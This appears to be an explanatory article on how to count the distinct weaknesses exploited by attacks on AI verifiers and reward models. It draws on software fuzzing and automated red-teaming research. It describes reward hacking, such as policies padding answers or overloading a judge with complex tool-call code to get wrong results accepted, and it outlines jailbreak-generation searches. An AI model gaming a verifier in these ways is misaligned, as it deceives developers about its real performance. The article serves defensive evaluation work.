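# Diversity of attacks on AI verifiers: different wording versus different weaknesses

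## What it means for two attacks to exploit the same weakness

A verifier is an AI model that scores another model's work, or accepts or rejects it. Developers use verifiers where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. Verifiers mark benchmark answers, choose the best of several drafts and, above all, supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model (the "policy") writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model is a verifier that learns from people's preferences between answers and gives each new answer a numerical score. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately. A judge is a language model that rules on an answer, often with a plain yes or no, and often by comparing it to a reference answer.

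An attack is an answer, or an edit to one, that gains a verifier's approval without deserving it. A weakness is a flaw in the verifier that makes attacks succeed. For example, if a verifier gives credit for length, a wrong answer padded with filler can exploit that weakness. Researchers collect hundreds of attacks, which can span many topics, styles and languages and still all exploit the same weakness. The text of the attacks is therefore a poor guide to whether they exploit different weaknesses.

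### Why people collect attacks

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and divides the errors into random ones, which don't depend on what the answer looks like, and systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, so systematic errors can do far more damage. In one study from the survey, Lv and colleagues flipped the reward on 40% of the training questions, and the policy still reached 72% on a maths test, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that wrongly rewarded one keyword, and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with clean rewards.

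The reason is how training uses the reward. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, the policy writes a group of answers to one question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces each answer in proportion to the result. If the verifier rejects seven of eight answers and wrongly accepts the other, the accepted answer's reward is about two and a half standard deviations above the average. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever got that answer accepted.

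Policies find such openings without being told to look for them. In the experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy learned padding within 150 training steps against over-generous verifiers. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and got wrong results accepted. The exploit stopped after the developers added a style check. Exploitation can also be hard to notice when the policy is making real progress. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), improvement and exploitation both increased as the training verifier's reward rose. On an outside medical benchmark, the policy with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

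*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, requires that a verifier used as a reward have no wrongly scored region that a search could find. Nobody can check every possible answer, so developers collect attacks instead. They use these attacks to estimate how vulnerable the verifier is and to harden it, either by adding a check, as in *Gaia2*, or by training the verifier to score the attacks correctly.

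Both uses depend on the right kind of variety. Surface diversity is how much attacks differ in wording, style, topic or any other feature that a reader could identify from their text. Weakness coverage is the share of a verifier's weaknesses that a set of attacks exploits. A developer who hardens a verifier wants high weakness coverage but can easily measure only surface diversity, because calculating coverage requires a full list of the verifier's weaknesses, which nobody has.

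### The usual measures

The simplest measures compare strings of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and BLEU, a score from machine translation, rises with the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced self-BLEU, which computes the BLEU of each text in a collection against all the others and averages the results. Lower values indicate more diversity, because the texts repeat one another less. The score depends heavily on the maximum length of the n-grams. For the same text generator, Zhu and colleagues got 0.916 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.408 with up to five.

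Embedding distance compares texts by meaning rather than exact wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) applies this measure to red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. It averages the cosine distance over all pairs of attacks that aim at the same behaviour, excluding very short and very long texts, and compares the result with the figure for the attacking model before training.

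Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that measures of both kinds may miss meaningful variation in how attacks work, and tests against human judgement partly support this. They prefer a grid with categories of harm on one side and styles of attack, such as role play or slang, on the other. A collection's diversity is the number of cells it fills. This is an improvement for their purpose, but a language model assigns the style by reading the attack, so by the definition above the grid still measures surface diversity, though with better labels.

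Such grids come from quality-diversity search, whose standard algorithm is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed it for problems like robot design, where an engineer may want the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight as well as the fastest overall. The user picks a measure of performance and some features of interest, then divides each feature into intervals to form a grid of cells. The algorithm generates random candidates, measures their performance and features, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a randomly altered copy of the candidate in it, and measures the copy. If the cell that matches the copy's features is empty or holds a worse candidate, the algorithm puts the copy there; otherwise it discards the copy. It stops when the computing budget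 runs out or enough cells are filled.

When the candidates are attacks on a verifier, performance is typically the amount of undeserved score an attack gains, and the features are labels such as the type and size of an edit. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) gives the usual summary measures. Coverage is the number of non-empty cells, and QD-Score is the sum of performance over those cells.

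Coverage in this sense measures how much of the grid is filled, which can differ from how many of the verifier's weaknesses have been found. Mouret and Clune note that a cell can stay empty because no candidate with those features exists or because the search failed to find one, so an empty cell in a grid of attacks may reflect a sound verifier or a poor search. The user drew the cell boundaries before anyone knew where the flaws lay, so one flaw may fill the whole grid. One cell may also hide several flaws, since the search keeps only the strongest attack in each cell. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) ran MAP-Elites with five types of edit at five sizes each. They concede that two edits in one cell may differ substantially in meaning and that whole families of edit may lie outside the grid. They also separately count the cells where the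 search scored at least one valid candidate, the cells where it found a working attack, and the cells where a repair comes with a valid upper limit on the remaining damage.

### Five attacks on a made-up verifier

A simple verifier shows how much diversity in wording can differ from diversity in the weaknesses exploited. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 0.02 points per word, and 0.5 points per assertive phrase (an expression of certainty that adds no argument). It accepts any answer that scores at least 3. A correct 50-word answer with no assertive phrases scores 2 + 1 = 3, just enough to pass.

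Five wrong answers also pass. Three contain no assertive phrases and pass because they are long, at 170, 160 and 180 words. Suppose the 170-word answer repeatedly restates the question, the 160-word answer gives irrelevant background, and the 180-word answer is in another language. The fourth answer is short, at 65 words, but contains five assertive phrases. The fifth combines length with assertive phrases, using 110 words and two such phrases.

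We can repair the verifier in two ways, one at a time. The first caps the credit for length at 50 words, so no answer can earn more than 1 point for length. The second removes the credit for assertive phrases and leaves the credit for length unchanged.

| Answer | Words | Assertive phrases | Original score | Length credit capped | No phrase credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 50 | 0 | 3.0, accepted | 3.0, accepted | 3.0, accepted |
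| Padded with the question | 170 | 0 | 3.4, accepted | 1.0, rejected | 3.4, accepted |
| Padded with background | 160 | 0 | 3.2, accepted | 1.0, rejected | 3.2, accepted |
| Padded, other language | 180 | 0 | 3.6, accepted | 1.0, rejected | 3.6, accepted |
| Assertive | 65 | 5 | 3.8, accepted | 3.5, accepted | 1.3, rejected |
| Mixed | 110 | 2 | 3.2, accepted | 2.0, rejected | 2.2, rejected |

The cap stops the padded answers, and removing phrase credit stops the assertive answer. Either repair stops the mixed answer, because it needs both weaknesses. The five wordings therefore exploit two weaknesses. With both repairs in place, no wrong answer can score above 1, so these are the only two weaknesses.

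Any wrong answer of 150 words or more passes the original verifier. A quality-diversity search over ten languages and fifty topics could fill all 500 cells with long answers, which would score as highly diverse on both self-BLEU and embedding distance. Its weakness coverage could still be one half. A developer who hardened the verifier against all 500 answers might fix the length problem completely, yet the verifier would still give credit for assertive phrases.

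Attacks with similar wording can also exploit different weaknesses. Deleting the mixed answer's two assertive phrases and adding 50 words of filler leaves most of the text the same, but the new answer depends on length alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI agents, has a counting rule for both situations. New prompt wording does not by itself make a new attack, and malicious instructions in web pages, emails and documents may all count as one attack if they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. Two attacks inside the same file count separately if one works because the model follows instructions and the other because a program runs. The catalogue counts 284 attacks this way.

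### Four tests for a shared weakness

Unlike the made-up verifier, whose formula anyone can read, a real verifier has billions of learned parameters, so investigators must infer a shared weakness from indirect evidence. They can compare the verifier's responses to the attacks, check whether a fix for one attack also stops another, work out which features of each answer led to its score, or compare the model's internal activity during each attack.

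A response vector is the list of a verifier's reactions to one attack across many questions or many versions of the verifier. Attacks with similar vectors may exploit the same weakness. Across the three versions in the table, every padded answer has the vector accept, reject, accept; the assertive answer has accept, accept, reject; and the mixed answer has accept, reject, reject. The method's main advantage is that an outsider who can only submit answers can still collect a vector by using different questions instead of different versions. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) applied the same idea to language models, with 11 attacks and 65 model versions, and found that three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in success.

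Response vectors can distinguish attacks only if the responses vary. On the original verifier alone, all five verdicts are the same, and the raw scores do not help much: the answer padded with background and the mixed answer both score exactly 3.2. Identical responses may only mean that the measurements cannot distinguish two flaws. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a similar problem in software, in an air traffic control simulator. Some of its automated checks computed their expected value with the code under test, so a planted fault changed both sides of the comparison and the check still passed. When Canedo rebuilt one such check using published flight procedure, it caught 8 more of 46 planted faults. Until then, those 8 had been indistinguishable from the faults that the checks still miss.

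Two unrelated attacks can also have similar vectors because some questions are harder to verify than others. If a verifier is unreliable on hard questions, unrelated attacks will all succeed on those questions and fail on the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, but note that the question's difficulty may explain part of it. An investigator can reduce the problem by measuring how often the verifier accepts ordinary wrong answers to each question and subtracting that rate from each attack's success rate, though this takes many more queries.

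Fix transfer is the more direct test, and it resembles the way software engineers define a bug by its fix. Someone repairs the verifier against one attack, without using the other, and then checks whether the other still works. This requires the ability to change the verifier, as well as a set of ordinary answers, both right and wrong, to check that the repaired verifier still grades correctly.

Without those ordinary answers, the test can be badly misleading. If the made-up verifier's passing score is raised from 3 to 4, all five attacks fail at once, which makes them appear to share one weakness that has now been repaired, but the plain correct answer fails too. Raising the passing score only to 3.3 stops the answer padded with background and the mixed answer but lets the other three through, so it groups attacks by strength and separates the padded answers from one another. A learned repair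 can do the same thing less visibly by slightly lowering all the verifier's scores. Shihab and Afrin guard against this in their own repairs by training on the original clean data alongside the attacks, so that the verifier cannot improve merely by scoring everything lower.

A repair can also be too narrow. A filter that rejects answers in the wrong language would stop the 180-word answer but not the other padded answers, and a careless reader would then count an extra weakness. Mixed attacks complicate the test further because more than one repair stops them. If a developer repairs the verifier against the mixed answer only, the cap on length would transfer to the padded answers, while removing phrase credit would transfer to the assertive answer instead. A single transfer result is therefore weak evidence, and repeating the repair from different starting points, or with different attacks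 held out, is worth the extra work.

Attribution means dividing an answer's score among its features. If two attacks get their scores from the same feature, they plausibly share a weakness. With the made-up formula, the division is exact, and the mixed answer gets 2.2 points from length and 1.0 from assertive phrases. With a neural network, an investigator has to estimate the division, either by rewriting parts of the answer and recording how the score changes, or by computing gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in the input. Either way, the investigator needs a list of candidate features, and any feature missing from it won't appear in the results.

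A feature can also contribute a large share of an attack's score without being the reason the attack succeeds. Length contributes 1.3 of the assertive answer's 3.8 points, about a third, yet capping the credit for length does not stop that attack. Assertive phrases contribute slightly less than a third of the mixed answer's score, but removing the credit for them does stop it. These shares depend on the baseline. Measured against a plain 50-word answer instead of an empty page, length adds only 0.3 points to the assertive answer, and this figure better predicts the effect of the repairs.

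*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) summarises the gradients that each response produces in the model and uses these summaries to sort the responses into two groups. Strong language models, standing in for a human expert, then label the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group. Two groups suit the method's purpose, which is to separate reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flawed reward) from honest work. The grouping cannot show how many kinds of hacking are present, because the designers fixed the number of groups in advance.

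The remaining test is to record the verifier's internal activity while it processes each attack and look for attacks that produce the same pattern. This requires access to the model's weights and, more importantly, controls for topic, language and length, which also affect the activity and can make attacks on the same weakness look different. Near the model's output, all successful attacks may look alike, whichever weakness they exploit, because they all end in "accept".

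*MechAudit-40* (2026) illustrates how much controls matter. It compared the internal signatures of 40 types of attack across several language models. The two types with the largest effects shared across models did not pass the controls for length and rare words that a causal claim would need, and no two models had consistently similar rankings of the attack types. How attacks are grouped also depends on what the investigator looks for. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) built maps of a model's activity with and without labels for hacking. Some exploit-related structure appeared without labels. A general hacking label put the reasoning behind exploits and their execution into one broad group, while labels for specific types of hack produced one group per type.

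When the results of the four tests conflict, fix transfer deserves the most weight because it involves changing the suspected flaw and seeing how the attacks are affected. Similar responses and similar activity are only correlations. Attribution is stronger evidence than those two but weaker than fix transfer, because it is an experiment that changes the answer rather than the verifier.

### How many weaknesses, and whose?

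The count of two weaknesses in the worked example depended on the choice of repairs. A broader repair would remove both bonuses and accept any answer that earns the 2 points for correctness. All five attacks would fail and the plain correct answer would still pass, so the repair would do more than make the verifier stricter. By this standard, the verifier had one weakness, which was giving credit for things other than correctness. A narrower repair would withhold length credit only from words that repeat the question. It would stop one padded answer but not the other two, so padding would look like several weaknesses. All of these descriptions are true of the same verifier, so a count of weaknesses is meaningful only with a statement of how broad one repair may be.

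Software security has the same difficulty and has settled it by convention. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a widely used list of software weaknesses, describes them at several levels of abstraction. The most general is the "pillar", such as incorrect calculation, followed by the increasingly specific "class", "base" and "variant". The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern how published vulnerabilities get identification numbers, recommend separate numbers for flaws that are "independently fixable" and a single number in cases of doubt. They leave the meaning of "independently fixable", and the number of vulnerabilities, to the judgement of whoever assigns the numbers. If a fix is incomplete, the remaining flaw may count as a new vulnerability or as the old one. Verifier research has no comparable convention yet, so totals from different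 papers are hard to compare.

The mixed answer is what MITRE calls a "composite", a case that needs several weaknesses at the same time, so that removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. It exploits only weaknesses that the other attacks also exploit, so the count stays at two. However, it belongs in two groups, which is a problem for any method that puts each attack in exactly one. *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling* (2021), which sorts failing software tests by their behaviour, explicitly assumes one root cause per failure. Under that assumption, the mixed answer must join either the padded answers or the assertive one. The count also depends on which attacks have been found. An investigator who had found only the mixed answer would see that either repair stops it and would reasonably record one weakness.

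Finally, a weakness is a property of a verifier, so which weakness an attack exploits, if any, depends on the verifier. If the verifier stopped giving credit for assertive phrases, the assertive answer would no longer be an attack, just a wrong answer that gets rejected. If a learned verifier instead had a single internal feature for thoroughness that responded to both length and assertive phrases, the same five texts would all exploit one weakness.

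Real verifiers differ at least this much. Gupta and Joshi report that one family of nearly empty answers raised the average false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, to 80.6% for a judge built on Llama-3-70B but only 6.0% for one built on GPT-o1. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about stacks of defences against prompts that try to get past a model's safety training. In its tests, one guard model let through 3% of attacks from one family and 19% from another. The paper argues that a diversity figure cannot be interpreted unless it is reported with the defences, the adversary and the target model that produced it.

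A verifier's weaknesses depend on its scoring rule as well as its model's weights. A process reward model scores each step, and a rule combines these scores into one for the whole solution. On one such model, Shihab and Afrin found 44 working padding attacks when the rule averaged the step scores, but only one when it took the lowest. A claim about weakness coverage therefore has to specify both the model and the scoring rule, and it no longer applies if developers change either.

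## Software fuzzing: many crashing inputs, few bugs

Software testers faced this counting problem before anyone trained a verifier, and they can often check their answer. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and recording which ones make it crash. A fuzzer typically starts from a few sample inputs and keeps altering them at random. One run can produce thousands of crashing inputs, many of which trigger the same bug. Crashing inputs correspond to attacks on a verifier, and bugs to its weaknesses.

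*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) defines a bug by its patch, the code change that repairs it. If one patch stops two inputs from crashing a program, both inputs exposed the same bug. This is fix transfer applied to code, and it assumes that the patch does not combine several repairs.

### Grouping crashes by path and by stack

Patches may arrive years after the crashes, so testers need a quicker way to sort the crashes. Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fuzzing and found that only about a quarter counted bugs directly. Most of the others counted crashes and used a rule of thumb to discard duplicates. Seven papers used each of the two most popular rules.

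One rule compares the path the program took through its code. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, records each jump from one block of code to another. It counts a crash as unique if the run made a jump that no earlier crash made, or skipped a jump that every earlier crash made. This rule can easily split one bug into several. Suppose a program takes one route for inputs that start with "a" and another for all other inputs, and both routes then call the same broken function. AFL would report two unique crashes for one bug.

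The other rule, stack hashing, compares the functions that were running when the program crashed. The call stack lists the function calls that have not yet finished, with the most recent on top. A tool condenses the top few entries, usually three to five, into a short code called a hash, and treats crashes with the same hash as duplicates.

The bug count depends on how many entries the tool includes in the hash. In an example from Klees and colleagues, a function called "format" corrupts some text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. Two other functions, f and g, call "format". The top three entries are the same for every such crash, so the tool correctly counts one bug. With five entries, the hash also includes f or g, and the tool counts two bugs. With only two entries, the tool merges this bug with any other bug that sends corrupted text to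 "prepare".

No setting is right for every bug. For this reason, some tools described in the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) compute both a coarse hash and a fine one. The survey also notes that some crashes happen far from the code that caused them, so the stack may not contain the faulty function.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well language models find bugs, still identifies each crash by the type of fault and up to three function names. The paper acknowledges that this method can count one defect several times if the program reaches it through different functions, but accepts this in exchange for stable labels that need no manual analysis.

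### Nine patches for 57,142 crashes

Klees and colleagues tested how far such counts can be from the truth by fuzzing an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that turns encoded C++ names back into readable ones. They used AFL and a variant, AFLFast, in repeated 24-hour runs and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's path rule had counted as unique. They then built 812 later versions of cxxfilt, one for each relevant code change made in the years since, and ran every crashing input on every version to see which change stopped the crash.

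Nine patches accounted for almost all of the crashes, so the path rule had counted each bug more than 6,000 times on average. Stack hashing with three entries did much better but still produced 595 hashes, about 66 per bug. The number of hashes per bug also varied greatly. One bug had 568 crashing inputs that all shared a single hash, while another had 31,103 inputs with 362 hashes.

Stack hashing also made the opposite error of grouping different bugs together, with about 16% of hashes shared by more than one bug. The rarest bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs. A tester who kept one crash per hash could have thrown away all evidence of that bug while still believing that there were hundreds of others.

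Three of the nine bugs caused 98% of the crashes. Every run found those three, but no run found all nine. Anyone who picked 100 crashes at random to guide repairs would expect about 98 to come from the same three bugs.

Inflated counts can also distort comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Counting distinct wordings could distort comparisons between methods of attacking a verifier in the same way.

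Counting bugs by patch can also produce errors. A code change can stop a crash by accident, for example by moving data around in memory, without fixing the bug. Klees and colleagues reduced this risk by adding tools that report memory errors even when the program does not crash. They also inspected each patch by hand and split one large batch of changes into five separate fixes. Four inputs stopped crashing for reasons they could not explain, and 98 still crashed the newest version. These problems might change the count of nine by a few, which is small compared with an error of several thousandfold. The more serious limitation is that the experiment covers only one program, and the inflation may be larger or smaller in others.

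### Grouping by what the crash report means

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) is newer and covers more programs. It compared four grouping methods on about 327,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs. The labelled crashes and one of the methods came from *Igor*, an earlier paper by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues. For each bug, *GPTrace* counted how many surplus groups a method created and how many other bugs ended up in the same groups.

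| Method | What it compares | Surplus groups per bug | Other bugs sharing a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | Hash of the call stack | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault | Blocks of code linked to crashing | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor | Shortest path that still triggers the bug | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| GPTrace | Embeddings of stack traces and error reports | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Stack hashing again split bugs, most of all in the program xmllint, where it made 825 groups for 8 bugs. The two methods based on execution paths mostly merged different bugs, whereas AFL's path rule splits them, so we can't tell whether a method will overcount or undercount bugs just from knowing that it uses paths. The DeFault figures come from Herter and colleagues' own reimplementation, because the original code was not public.

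GPTrace had the best balance. It embeds the program's reaction instead of the input, so its closest equivalent for verifiers is comparing response vectors. The results depended on the embedding model. With the main model, GPTrace made 22 groups for xmllint's 8 bugs, but with either of two others it put every crash into one group.

That single group shows how a summary score can hide missed bugs. A common score, purity, is the share of crashes caused by the most common bug in their group. The xmllint group scored a respectable 79%, because one bug caused 79% of the crashes, even though the grouping missed seven of the eight bugs.

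A system that can write patches can use them to group crashes without comparing traces. *PatchIsland* (2026), which repairs vulnerabilities automatically, runs each new crash against the patches it has already generated. When it produces a new patch, it also retests the crashes waiting in the queue. It then groups crashes that the same patch stops. The grouping is only as good as the patches, since a patch that merely disabled the affected feature would stop unrelated crashes too.

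### Estimating what remains unseen

Even a perfect grouping covers only the bugs found so far. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology to estimate what is missing. An ecologist who samples insects in a forest cannot list every species, but the number of species seen only once helps estimate how many remain unseen. In fuzzing, the inputs are the insects, and a "species" can be a bug, a path or any other category that inputs are sorted into.

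The estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, take any find and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new at that point only if no other find was of the same kind. The share of finds for which this is true is f₁ / n. As Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain, this estimate is correct on average for a sample with one find fewer. It is therefore slightly too high for the full sample.

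Suppose an attacker has 200 successful attacks on a verifier. If we sort them by wording, 180 wordings occur once and ten occur twice, so we estimate that about 90% (180/200) of further successes would have a new wording. If we sort the same attacks by weakness, we find six weaknesses, only one of which occurs once, so we estimate that about 0.5% (1/200) of further successes would reveal a new weakness. Both estimates are correct, but a developer who judged progress by the first would keep collecting attacks long after the search had almost stopped finding new weaknesses.

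Böhme also uses a related formula, Chao1, to estimate the total number of kinds. It adds roughly f₁² / 2f₂ to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. For the wordings, this gives about 1,800. If one of the six weaknesses occurs twice, the estimated total for weaknesses is 6.5.

The figure of 0.005 is imprecise because it is based on a single attack. A weakness that accounts for one in every 200 successful attacks has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 200 successes. The figure is also the chance per successful attack, so if the 200 successes took 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new weakness is about 1 in 10,000.

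More importantly, the estimate covers only the weaknesses this attacker would reach. Böhme compares a fuzzer's limits to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. Against the made-up verifier, an attacker who only pads answers could collect 200 successes, all through the length weakness. No weakness would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be zero, even though the attacker never discovered that the verifier also gives credit for assertive phrases. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is sound, and a reason to try a different attacker.

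The formula also assumes that the attacker's habits stay the same. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reached new code and alters them further. In Böhme's tests on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the runs went on, but adaptation could cause large errors early. Ten minutes into one run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The extrapolation predicted 71.7% after five more minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later presented estimators for searches whose chance of hitting a given error rises over time.

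Attackers of verifiers can adapt much more strongly than fuzzers. A policy in reinforcement learning may settle on one exploit and repeat it, which drives the estimate towards zero however many other weaknesses the verifier has. Quality-diversity search keeps only one attack per cell, so if we treat the cells as kinds, every kind in the final collection occurs exactly once and the estimate is always 1. Calculating the estimate properly requires a log of every successful attack, including those the search discarded.

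### Why a learned verifier has no patches

A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code and leaving the rest of the program alone. Developers can do something similar for a verifier by adding a rule around the model, such as a cap on the credit for length. To repair the model itself, they usually have to retrain it, which changes parameters that many behaviours share, so they can't confine the repair to one flaw.

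In experiments on small neural networks, retraining on one group of similar mistakes fixed most of that group and some mistakes in other groups. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped the mistakes of two image classifiers by their features and treated each group as one fault. The researchers retrained each network on its original data plus 85% of one group, then tested it on the rest of that group and on the other groups. On average, retraining corrected 67% of the held-out mistakes for one classifier and 69% for the other, along with 28% and 30% of the mistakes in other groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, ran the same check on four tasks, including malware detection and film reviews. Retraining fixed 67% to 87% of the target group and 16% to 32% of the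 others.

Both papers conclude that different groups represent different faults. The gap suggests that mistakes within a group have something in common, but the separation is much weaker than with software patches. Some of the improvement in other groups may not reflect shared faults, because the groups contain only inputs that the original network got wrong. Its score on them starts at zero, so any change to the network can only raise it. Retraining on the original data alone would show how much of the improvement comes from retraining itself.

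Retraining can also make a model fail on inputs it used to get right, which researchers call a "negative flip". *MUSCLE* (2024) found that negative flip rates exceeded 60% in some language model updates. Those included moves to a new generation of model, a much larger change than a typical repair. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal warning sign of such flips. A developer who retrains a verifier against one attack therefore cannot assume that its other weaknesses have stayed the same.

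With a learned verifier, the patch test gives a percentage instead of a yes or no. Suppose that retraining against padded answers cuts the success rate of assertive answers from 90% to 60%. The drop could mean that both kinds of answer exploit the same weakness, or only that the verifier has become stricter. To tell which, an investigator needs both the usual check on ordinary answers and a comparison with a second copy of the verifier, retrained for just as long on data without the padded answers.

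## Diversity scores for text, tested against human judgement

Fuzzing researchers could check their bug counts against patches. Researchers who automate attacks on language models seldom have such a check, and most measure diversity from the text of the attacks. Their systems mainly attack chat models, not verifiers. An attack is a prompt that gets a chat model, the "target", to give a harmful response, and a separate classifier or judge decides whether the response is harmful. The target's reaction is the most direct evidence of why a prompt worked, but most of these systems use it only to measure success.

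### What red-teaming systems count as different

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the grid of harm categories and attack styles by adapting MAP-Elites to prompts. The grid has ten harm categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play. The search picks a prompt from the grid and a destination cell, then has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's category and style. It discards the new prompt if BLEU shows too much overlap with the original. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the response with the one drawn by the prompt already in the destination cell. The search keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe response.

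The search therefore assigns each prompt to a cell before the prompt is written, and no classifier checks the assignment afterwards. Samvelyan and colleagues left out that check because a classifier can be inaccurate. A prompt meant as role play counts as role play even if the rewriting model wrote something else. The target's response affects which prompt wins a cell, but not which cell a prompt competes for. One of the paper's two success measures counts a prompt as successful only if the response violates the cell's risk category, but neither measure checks the prompt's style.

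After 2,000 rounds against two Llama models, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked, but this doesn't show that the models had 92 different weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this kind of search partly because a prompt that works for one type of harm may work for another after small changes, and their method did beat a version that wrote every prompt from scratch. Reuse makes the search efficient, but we would also expect it to work if many cells shared a weakness. Retraining a target on the collected prompts made it more resistant to new attacks, but the retraining used the whole collection at once, so the result can't show which cells share a weakness.

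Keeping more prompts per cell makes the total look far larger. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) kept every prompt whose response passed a harmfulness threshold. Against one model, they collected 10,418 prompts with unique text, roughly a hundred per cell, where the original method gave 100. They report similar diversity for both methods, about 0.84 on a scale of one minus self-BLEU. Self-BLEU is slow to compute on large collections, so they calculated it only for the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, which means the 0.84 covers only about a hundred of the 10,418 prompts.

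Other systems have no grid and train the attacker by reinforcement learning. Early versions rewarded only harmful responses, and the attacker ended up with a handful of distinct prompts. Hong and colleagues (2024) added a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones, based partly on average embedding similarity to all of them. As past prompts accumulated, each new one barely changed the average, so the attacker could repeat one unusual prompt and keep collecting the bonus. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours among past prompts, so repeating a prompt no longer earns the bonus. It keeps a bonus for low n-gram overlap with earlier prompts. It also stops rewarding extra harmfulness once a response passes a threshold, which leaves the attacker freer to pursue novelty.

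Both bonuses depend only on the prompt's text. The target's response determines whether a prompt passes the threshold and, in the final evaluation, whether it is one of the successes whose diversity the paper reports. At a success rate of about 87%, DiveR-CT scored 0.75 on reversed self-BLEU (higher means more diverse), and the method of Hong and colleagues scored 0.57.

Another result from the same paper suggests that such scores can fail to detect when a whole category of attacks is missing. DiveR-CT found no cybersecurity attacks with the original harm classifier, but it found some when Zhao and colleagues switched to a classifier that covers more topics. Yet one of their embedding-based scores was 0.110 at high success rates with either classifier.

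Varied text was still useful for repairing a model. Zhao and colleagues retrained a small chat model on prompts from each attacker and tested it on three outside collections of attacks. The prompts from DiveR-CT protected the model better than those from the less diverse attackers, one of which had nearly the same success rate. The researchers attribute the difference to broader coverage, which is plausible, but they did not measure how many weaknesses each set of prompts exploited.

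In Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, Wang and colleagues combined the grid with trained attackers. They trained several attackers, gave each its own share of the styles, and periodically reassigned the styles according to what each attacker produced most often. When an attacker writes a prompt for category c and style s, its reward is the product of three estimates:

reward = P(category c, given prompt and response) × P(style s, given prompt) × harmfulness of the response.

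In this system the target's reaction does affect the diversity measure through the category, but the category records only the kind of harm in the response, which reveals little about why the target complied. The style is closer to a weakness, but it doesn't depend on the target's reaction. The method filled 97% to 99% of the grid on three targets, compared with 75% to 81% for the strongest earlier method. Those figures include cells whose prompts failed.

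Two papers from November 2026 still measure diversity from text, and both state the limits of doing so. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* trained an attacker against a target that was also learning to resist. It used the target's responses to calculate the reward and the success rate, but measured diversity as the embedding distance between prompts. By the twelfth round, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original value in three runs. Over the same period, the share of test behaviours for which the first prompt worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

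Embedding distance also depends on length. Before training, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 among the longest third. Prompts grew during training, reaching about twice their original length in two runs. Among pairs of similar length, the attackers kept 68% to 72% of the distance, so longer prompts may account for part of the apparent loss of diversity.

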